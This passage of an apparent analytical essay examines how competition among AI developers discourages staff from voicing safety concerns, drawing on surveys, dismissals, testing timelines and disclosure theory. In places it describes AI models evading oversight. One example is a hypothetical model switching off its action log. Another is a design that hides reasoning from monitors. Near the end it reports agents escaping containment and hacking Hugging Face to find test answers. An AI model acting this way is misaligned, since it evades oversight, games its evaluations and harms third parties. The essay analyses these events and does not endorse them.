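Competition between developers can lower the personal risk of speaking up as well as raise it. Astral Codex Ten argues that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable, so companies are already reluctant to fire them, particularly dozens at once. This protects star researchers more than junior testers or contractors. Speaking as part of a large group also helps. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter had 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), which makes it harder for a manager to single out one signer for retaliation.

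An employee's decision depends on the penalty they expect, whether or not the company intends one. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that three safety researchers whose dismissal from OpenAI became public in October 2026 told the company's board that their firing was terrifying for those who remained. It also reports that a research manager at OpenAI wrote in an internal note that the company does not fire people for voicing concerns. Employees will estimate a higher C if they believe the researchers than if they believe the company.

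Speaking up can also lower an employee's standing, even if no one punishes her. In September 2026 Reuters published testimony that those who build are celebrated more than those who urge caution. If that is right, a tester who delays a launch will be admired less than if she had helped with it. This fits what Milliken and colleagues heard from the 40 employees in their study, who worried more about how others would see them than about punishment. Competition probably strengthens the effect, because everyone at the company can see the success of launching first, but not an accident that a warning prevented.

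Some people who follow the industry think speaking up is less futile than employees believe. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections have achieved a lot for the modest effort put into them. This is partly because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. On this view, competition for researchers raises p and could offset some of the reduction caused by competition for customers.

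The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports insiders with concerns, has collected 6 cases of named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. AIWI credits one insider's testimony with shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and another's reports to American regulators with contributing to the recall of two million vehicles. A collection like this naturally features people whose warnings had consequences. Both insiders also got results through authorities outside their companies, so Ana can learn little from their cases about her chances with the safety committee.

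The rule has odd implications when the harm is enormous. If Ana scored the harm at 10,000 instead of 100, she ought to speak despite the rival even with a 1 percent chance of success, since 0.01 × 4,000 = 40 is still twice what she personally stands to lose. By this arithmetic, career concerns should rarely silence someone who sincerely believes that her company may cause human extinction. She might still keep quiet if she thought a delay would help a worse rival, or if so many colleagues were already speaking up that her voice would add nothing. If people reason at all like this, a race should most strongly suppress moderate concerns, such as a log that sometimes switches off, which few people would risk a job for.

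Employees don't decide by calculation, and some speak because they feel morally obliged to. Labenz took his worries about the testing of GPT-4 to OpenAI's board, and the company dropped him from the testing programme. He said his position had been relatively easy because he had no income or shares from the company to lose.

### What AI staff have told researchers

Most of the survey evidence on staff at frontier developers comes from AIWI. It sent anonymous questionnaires through its own network, with a separate link for each company, and later added a public call for responses. Karl Koch, its founder, went through the results on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025, while the survey was still open:

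- About half of the respondents had low confidence in their own ability to assess risks.
- All of them were "not confident at all or not very confident" that the government would understand or act on a concern.
- More than 90 percent did not know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- 55 percent worked for a company that says it has a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that the policy existed.

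Koch gave percentages and not numbers of people, so it's hard to say how far a few more answers could have moved them. He thinks that only a few thousand people in the world are placed to see the gravest risks, so even a good sample would be small. The way AIWI recruited also matters. People who answer a whistleblowing group's questions have probably thought about the subject more than their colleagues have. That would make them more suspicious of their employers than average, but also better informed, so ignorance of company policies may be even more common than 55 percent suggests. (The figure is also from 2025, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* has since reported that Anthropic was preparing to publish its policy.)

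One respondent, whose words AIWI rephrased, found it "really challenging to distinguish between appropriate and inappropriate concerns" and saw a risk of turning minor issues into major crises. If half of the staff share this doubt, much of their silence comes from uncertainty rather than a lack of courage. Competition could still add to that silence, because a false alarm harms a developer more when a rival is close behind.

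Employees also suspect that a report would be ineffective or even a trap, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page from its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on how to report a concern, which, if true, would discourage people from taking it.

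AIWI's post *Call on AI Companies* says that research and engineering depend on discussion and that staff routinely raise concerns internally, especially about matters less clear-cut than fraud or bribery. AIWI also formed an "okay" impression of at least one company's system from conversations with insiders. It points out that about three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisations. That figure can't show how common silence is, because it covers only people who eventually spoke up.

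How much employees say also depends on who is asking. Homewood and colleagues cite research on audits in which employees told outside reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management, but also list the risk that employees will censor themselves in front of reviewers.

### The 82 percent headline

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82 percent of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and that 54 percent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40 percent said they feared losing equity.

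The headline was about safety, but the survey covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. The 82 percent would include an engineer who didn't mention during a sales demonstration that the product gets dates wrong. "AI workers" is also a far larger group than the staff of frontier developers.

The survey came from Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm. A few months earlier, its founder had admitted that 15 people named on the firm's emails to journalists did not exist, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). She said the names and pictures came with email accounts the firm had bought as a stopgap after a technical problem a few months before. But Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reported that journalists had found such pitches in their inboxes from 2025. Nobody should take the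 survey's respondents on trust from a company that had recently invented staff and that benefits from attention-grabbing numbers. This doesn't prove that the survey is false, however, and the Tech.eu journalist had received plenty of legitimate pitches from the firm.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is slightly lower than the 85 percent that Milliken and colleagues found among ordinary employees more than twenty years ago. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but a high rate of silence in AI companies is not evidence that competition caused it. To show that, researchers would have to find more silence where rivals are closer, or employees who say they kept quiet because of a rival. The fears in Movchan's results are about careers and equity, which people have in any well-paid industry.

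Some employees may also be quiet because they have no concerns to raise. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's article on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, reports results suggesting that they aren't concerned. Not all of the researchers worked at frontier developers, whose staff may worry more. Still, an employee who fears catastrophe can't infer from her colleagues' silence that they share the fear and are hiding it.

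AIWI's newer survey, developed with Coventry University, could settle some of this. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them, how they evaluate a concern and which channels they would use. To keep out impostors without collecting names, AIWI controls where it recruits, asks about small details that only an insider would know, and removes inconsistent responses. AIWI has promised a report, but respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, so it may be hard to compare staff at a leading company with staff at one close behind.

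## Contracts, equity and dismissal

To guess what she risks by voicing a safety concern, an employee can look at what happened to people who spoke up before. Four disputes between 2024 and 2026, three at OpenAI and one at xAI, provide some evidence. All four became public because someone objected, so they don't show how often developers punish or welcome warnings.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over years of work. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI was pushing departing employees to sign an agreement or lose equity that had already vested. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising the company, even using facts that were already public.

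Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. AIWI adds that this was 85 percent of his family's net worth. A new job at a rival wouldn't replace savings on that scale.

A non-disparagement clause of this kind mainly takes effect after an employee leaves, when it stops her from publicly explaining her exit in a way that would embarrass the company. It also weakens her position while she is still employed, because a threat to resign is less worrying to the company if she will have to keep quiet afterwards.

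The agreements also hid how many former employees had something to say, so their silence was not good evidence that they were content. According to a post on the forum LessWrong cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 people for life, and only five of them had publicly confirmed their release.

OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but politicians kept asking about them. Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* reports that five lawmakers wanted details of the company's employee agreements, after news that anonymous insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Republican senator Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements that August.

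Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any developer could still offer its staff similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to test that in court, and the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to keep them quiet. A federal bill introduced in May 2025 would make contracts that waive its whistleblower rights unenforceable, but Congress had not passed it as of August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

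### An executive who opposed a product

Ryan Beiermeister was the vice president in charge of OpenAI's product policy team, which writes the rules for how people may use the company's products. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed the plan. She also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak and that the company couldn't reliably keep adult content away from teenagers.

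OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. Its stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the company also said she had made valuable contributions.

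No public evidence settles which account is right. Landymore hints that the allegation was connected to a mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister had started, but offers no evidence. Thubron reports that an OpenAI advisory council on well-being had also asked the company to reconsider the launch, so she was not alone in objecting to it. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, she had voiced her objection and management knew about it.

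### The xAI lawsuit

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early employee and rose to a leadership position within months. He says he repeatedly warned the company about its chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards he proposed. Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* reports Kim's allegations that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway", said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European rules required. Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of September 15, 2025. Instead, he says, Ba called him in and told him they should part ways.

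Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock offering. The first claim in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, is retaliation under section 1102.5(b) of the California Labor Code. He also claims wrongful discharge and seeks damages. Leodex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination* reports that he is also trying to recover equity he forfeited.

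The choice of law affects how Kim has to describe his warnings. According to Bullock and Arnold, California's general whistleblower statute protects only reports of broken laws. So as well as saying that Grok was dangerous, Kim says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Ana would struggle to do the same with her log, since it isn't obvious what law a model breaks by switching the log off.

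The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so only Kim's account is available. There seems to be no public report yet of a ruling or settlement. Ba left xAI in February 2026. A law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, suggests that a win for Kim could confirm that the statute covers people who complain only inside their company.

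The complaint gives only Kim's side, and Kim's lawyers will have picked the most damaging remarks. If the complaint is accurate, the obstacle was one manager, since Kim says that Musk had told xAI to test its models properly and eventually stepped in over the coding model. The dismissal would then have kept a warning from leaders who might have acted on it.

### Three researchers and a leak inquiry

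OpenAI's reasoning models, introduced in late 2024, write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers read this chain of thought for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang helped write an influential 2025 paper urging companies to preserve it, and all three later worked on safety at OpenAI.

In 2026 they argued inside the company against new designs that would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, reports that Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to rule out such designs together. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also had OpenAI's permission to discuss it when he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt,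 then chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood, which were investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. To find the source, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1.

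Each describes a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three reply that Wang had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access. They say she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

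OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter but does not specify the breach. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, and that the use of Signal, though not an approved tool, was not the only reason for the dismissals. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators.

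The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader "strongly" agreed with these requests in the internal memo denying that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi remarks that the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

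The evidence of a chilling effect is mostly second-hand. Korbak says that former colleagues told the three they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is an interested party, but those colleagues might also confide in him. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had said nothing publicly about the dismissals. They may have been afraid, or they may not have known what had happened.

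On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They asked for answers by November 13 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR, so the dismissals did not end its work with outside evaluators, as the researchers had feared they would. However, the three regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

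Under one of those terms, if an employee like Ana approaches Apollo Research, one of the four, and is not on an approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Staff now have a clearer rule than Korbak says he had, but it doesn't help them raise a concern in private.

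### When the risk is also the secret

A developer with close rivals has legitimate reasons to guard its designs. The Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came weeks after police arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Anthropic, which made its own agreement with METR that autumn, also told staff not to share model architectures with the evaluators, because of the risk of leaks. But a company that is allowed to dismiss people for revealing secrets can also use secrecy as an excuse to dismiss a critic. How believable the excuse is depends on what the person revealed.

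Suppose that Ana tells an outside safety researcher one of these things about her company:

- **A training method.** The company has found a way to train its models with half the usual computing power.
- **A failed safety test.** The new model switched off the log of its actions in 3 trials out of 100.
- **A failed test that reveals the method.** The company's monitors caught 90 percent of bad behaviour in the old model but catch only 40 percent in the new one, because the new design does most of its reasoning without writing it down.

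If a rival learned the training method, it could halve its costs. The outsider would learn almost nothing about whether the model is dangerous. The company could fairly dismiss Ana for disclosing the method, and it would have the same reason to do so if she had never mentioned safety.

The result about the log gives a rival nothing to copy. Disclosing it could still hurt the company, because a rival might guess that the launch will slip or mention the fault to a customer, but the harm would come from the bad news itself. A manufacturer of faulty brakes would be hurt in the same way, and few people would accept that the fault was a trade secret. Details that would help someone attack the system are an exception, because a company has good reason to keep them quiet until it has fixed the problem.

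The fall from 90 percent to 40 percent is much harder to deal with. If Ana reports the two numbers without the cause, the outsider can't tell whether the company has a bug it will fix next week or a design it can't monitor at all. If she includes the cause, a rival may learn which design is worth trying. The dispute over Astra involved the same problem. Nobody can warn that a company's new architecture hides a model's reasoning without revealing that the company has or is considering such an architecture. Such a warning both reports a danger and gives away a secret, so the employee and the company can describe it differently and both be honest.

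The risk of a secret reaching a rival depends partly on whom an employee tells. An evaluator or official who has agreed to keep the cause of a danger confidential can judge the danger without revealing its cause to competitors, though each extra person who knows a secret makes a leak slightly more likely. Bullock and Arnold think it sensible that the federal bill protects warnings about danger only when they are made to the government or to someone inside the company. A law that also covered warnings to the press might let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to competitors.

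Competition also changes how much information a company treats as secret. Even a hint about which design the leader is testing may be valuable to a rival two months behind, though it would hardly matter to one two years behind. As the gap narrows, confidentiality rules cover more of what a safety tester knows. This can happen even if no one at the company wants to hide a danger.

### Proof and suspicion

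Judging whether a dismissal was retaliation requires knowing whether the company would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had never complained. Outsiders can almost never know this.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he described as a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. By his account, in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, he was told that a memo he had written about the company's security was the reason for "a firing and not a warning". If that is right, the leak was a real offence, but the memo determined the punishment. Such a dismissal is partly a pretext and partly deserved, and it would be very hard to recognise from outside.

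In the 2026 case OpenAI has given no such detail. thezvi accepts that a company may have legal and ethical grounds for keeping good reasons for a dismissal private. Fair and vindictive employers would therefore often issue similar statements, so a reader can't learn much from the vagueness of OpenAI's. Some evidence also favors OpenAI. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so, which suggests that it had tolerated open criticism until then.

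However, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord committing the company to work with an outside evaluator. Balesni has allowed for a less sinister explanation, writing that part of him wished it were only a badly run investigation by paranoid people who hadn't slept enough, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

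Unclear rules make this worse. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If so, many of his colleagues probably use them too. When many employees break a rule, managers can choose which of them to dismiss and still truthfully cite the violation. Figures on how OpenAI has treated employees who used disappearing messages but had not criticized the company would be far more informative than another denial.

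A dismissal can silence colleagues even if they aren't sure it was punishment for speaking up. In the earlier example with no rival, Ana valued speaking at 30 and put her chance of dismissal at 10 percent, for an expected loss of 10. Suppose her company then dismisses an outspoken colleague, and she thinks there is a one in three chance that it did so because he spoke up. She puts her own chance of dismissal at 80 percent if the company punishes warnings, and still at 10 percent if it doesn't. Her overall chance is ⅓ × 80 + ⅔ × 10, or about 33 percent. This raises her expected loss to about 33, which is more than the 30 she gains by speaking, so she says nothing.

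Ana has stopped speaking up even though she thinks the company is probably innocent. A civil court would generally need to find retaliation more likely than not, so a company could win in court and still have frightened its staff. Ana would reason the same way if the dismissal was entirely justified but nobody could explain why. Sayidali and colleagues make a similar point about Beiermeister's case, arguing that almost nobody can prove retaliation and that the people still at the company draw their own lesson from what happened.

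Staff who report anonymously to a journalist may still be identified. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* recounts a February 2026 report by The Information that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT to help trace leaks. The team gave it access to internal documents, emails and Slack messages. When staff entered a published article, the tool compared it with this material to identify who had had access to the leaked information.

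Repeated leaks make it especially easy to narrow down suspects this way. If 40 people could open one leaked memo and 50 could open another, perhaps only five could open both. But the search only identifies who had access, so it can throw suspicion on four people who leaked nothing. It works equally well against someone who sold a training method and someone who warned a reporter about a failed test.

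The report rests on a single anonymous source, but it may still deter people, since an employee only has to believe that such a tool exists. It hadn't stopped them altogether by then. The anonymous reports in AIWI's collection, which all came out through journalists, run up to that same month.

### What competition adds to the cost

A company with no rivals would still dislike criticism, so it helps to ask which of these costs would exist without a race.

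The exit agreements would probably have existed without competition. Non-disparagement clauses are common in the technology industry, according to Bullock and Arnold, and a ban on repeating public facts doesn't protect secrets. But competition raised the amount of money at stake, because investors value the leading developers highly in the expectation that they will win. A $2 million stake that kept pace with the tenfold rise in OpenAI's valuation since early 2024 would now be worth $20 million. Some employees may have become rich enough to speak freely, but only if their wealth is not in the shares that the company threatens to take away.

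Beiermeister's case could have happened at almost any consumer company. xAI's Grok already had an adult mode, and Thubron describes OpenAI as following it after earlier resistance. Competition with Grok would help explain why OpenAI wanted the product, but it explains much less about why the company dismissed her.

Kim's lawsuit contains the most direct allegation of competitive pressure, because a manager whose company has no rivals has less reason to prefer an unsafe model to a weak one. But Musk faced the same rivals as Ba and, according to Kim, wanted the tests done. "AI will kill us all anyway" isn't about competitors either. It sounds more like the sense of futility that keeps employees quiet, though here it comes from their manager.

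Competition played a larger part in OpenAI's leak inquiry than in the other cases. A secret architecture is valuable mainly because rivals might copy it, so without rivals the company would have had much less reason to search people's phones. But the article about Astra was also embarrassing, because it suggested that OpenAI was making its models harder to monitor despite warnings from its own researchers. Even without competitors, the company might have wanted to find the source.

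## Testing time and public disclosure

Unlike contracts and dismissals, which can only silence someone who already has a concern, a launch date can prevent a concern from forming, because testers who run out of time may never find the fault. If they do find it, the date gives managers a reason to launch anyway and the company a reason to publish the finding late or not at all.

### From six months to a few days

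On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models' dangers from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, they had days with o3, which OpenAI was then preparing to release, and sources attributed the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

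Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reproduces some of what the testers told the newspaper. One tester who worked on o3 said the company wanted to release it faster because there was more demand for it, and called this "reckless". A tester also said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less.

The tests had become narrower as well as shorter. OpenAI had promised to test customised versions of its models, trained further on specialised material such as data about viruses, to see what someone determined to misuse them could get out of them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. It also ran some tests on unfinished versions of a model, called checkpoints, rather than on the version it released.

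OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The point about automation is fair for some faults. Suppose, as before, that Ana's model switches off its log in 3 trials out of 100. If she has time to run 20 trials by hand, she has a 46 percent chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.97²⁰). A script that runs 200 trials overnight raises that to 99.8 percent. But somebody has to think of checking the log first, so a faster script doesn't help much with a danger that nobody has imagined yet. According to AIWI's summary of the Financial Times story, some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into a six-month test.

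If Ana never finds the fault, she has no concern to withhold. She would truthfully answer in a survey that she had never kept quiet, and a hotline or legal protection would not change what she reports. A race could therefore lead people at a company to raise fewer concerns about risk even if none of them is afraid to speak up.

Staff may also not know which tests their company has promised, in which case they can't object when one is skipped. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, which made it hard to know what OpenAI had committed to, whether it had kept its word and who was responsible.

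Short testing periods at OpenAI go back at least to GPT-4o in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had nine days to test that model's safety before the launch. That summer, The Washington Post reported that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

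### Testing periods in 2026

Developers seldom publish how long their own staff spend on testing, but outside evaluators often give their dates. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected some of them:

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About 1 week for most of the work |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 4 weeks from first access to release |
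| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

A week or two of testing was still normal in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic allowed no more time than OpenAI. These figures understate total testing time because the companies' own testers can start while a model is still in training.

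The timing of test results matters as much as the length of testing. METR had preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, and OpenAI released the model six days later. The argument's third premise, that a warning is in effect a proposal to delay, is almost literally true when a tester reports a fault that close to release, but a tester who reports the same fault two months earlier is only asking an engineer to fix it.

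Governments now affect the timetable too. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), the period is down from 90 days and the scheme is voluntary.

The same government may have kept other evaluators from testing new models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Evaluators can lose access for reasons unrelated to a rival's launch date.

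### Google overrides its reviewers

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. In April, The New York Times reported that two employees whose job was to review the product had recommended against releasing it because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, the head of their group, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks.

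Bloomberg published a similar account that April. One employee had found that Bard's advice on scuba diving could get a diver killed. Gennai told the reporters that she had added risks to the reviewers' list. She also said that it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether to launch, and that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited experimental release.

The reviewers voiced their concerns and the company went ahead anyway. But if the Times' sources are right about the document, the senior leaders may never have learned that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch. In that case, the reviewers weren't overruled, as Ben was, but their recommendation wasn't properly passed on. A rule that reviewers' recommendations must go to the top unedited would then have helped.

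The timing suggests that competition mattered. Google had similar technology before ChatGPT and was cautious about releasing it. Bloomberg reported that Google's leaders became more willing to take risks after they declared a competitive emergency in December 2022. They may still have judged the risk of releasing Bard correctly. Google labelled it an experiment and gave users access gradually, and the chatbot became known for factual mistakes rather than for causing injuries.

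### When it pays to publish bad news

A company that knows about a risk also has to decide whether to tell the public. Economists' first answer to this question was optimistic. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that companies may reveal everything even if no law requires it, a result known as unravelling.

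Suppose many companies each sell a model, and the models' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Customers will pay more for a safer model, so assume for simplicity that a model's value to its maker equals the score customers believe it has. A company can keep its score private but can't lie about it.

If every company is silent, customers assume that each model is average and value it at 50. Every company with a score above 50 then gains by publishing. Customers conclude that the silent companies have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Now every company above 25 gains by publishing, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5. This continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, so customers assume that any silent company has a score of 0.

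Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), added a cost of publishing, such as the help that the information gives to competitors. Suppose this cost is 10. A company with a score of 18 would get 18 − 10 = 8 by publishing. If customers value silent companies at 10, it does better by saying nothing. In general, a company whose score is exactly at the cut-off t must do equally well either way. With a cost of c, that means

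t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

The right-hand side is t/2 because the silent companies' scores run from 0 to t. Each extra unit of cost therefore moves the cut-off by two:

| Cost of publishing | Companies that publish | Value of a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All scores above 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Scores above 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Scores above 50 | 25 |
| 50 or more | None | 50 |

A close race probably makes disclosure more harmful to a developer, because a detailed safety report can contain the technical hints that a close rival values most. The last column of the table shows a side effect of withholding safety information: as more companies do it, customers think less badly of each one, so a dangerous developer can hide among safer ones that are only protecting their secrets.

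Companies may also stay silent even when publishing would help no rival. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), pointed out that unravelling breaks down if outsiders don't know whether the company has any information to disclose. Outsiders can see that a model has come out without a safety report, but they can't tell that an incident report is missing if they haven't heard of the incident.

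Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company 100 in lost business, while staying silent would cost it only 10 because outsiders who hear nothing are only slightly suspicious. The company therefore stays silent. Now suppose that outsiders might discover the incident themselves, which would cost the company 150 because it would also look like a cover-up. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, silence costs 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 10 = 80 on average, which is still less than 100. At 70 percent, silence costs 108 on average, so the company does better to disclose.

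### Late reports and unpublished research

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. In 2025, several came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card the following month.

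If unravelling worked well here, customers would have assumed the worst and gone elsewhere, but there is little sign that they did. The companies also had innocent explanations, such as that the model was experimental or not advanced enough to need a report. A customer who finds the explanation plausible has little reason to treat silence as bad news. Publishing late hurts the company even less than not publishing, since the report eventually appears, but a late report can't help anyone decide whether to start using the model.

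A report published on time can still omit the most useful result. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave the older GPT-4o's result on a biological task after customised training, but no such result for newer models. Daniel Kokotajlo complained at the time that no law required the companies to tell the public what their models could do, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. California's 2025 law now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but it lets them decide much of the detail.

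In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. AIWI counts four sources for the story. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI that September, wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other team member had also left.

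OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that because OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as doing research, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

Verrecchia's theory of disclosure costs explains little here, because a study of job losses gives rivals no technical help. Dye's explanation fits better, because outsiders can't tell which studies a company has finished and shelved. Competition doesn't force every developer to keep quiet about job losses. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, according to eWeek.

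### Who knew what about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the closed system meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to their tests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

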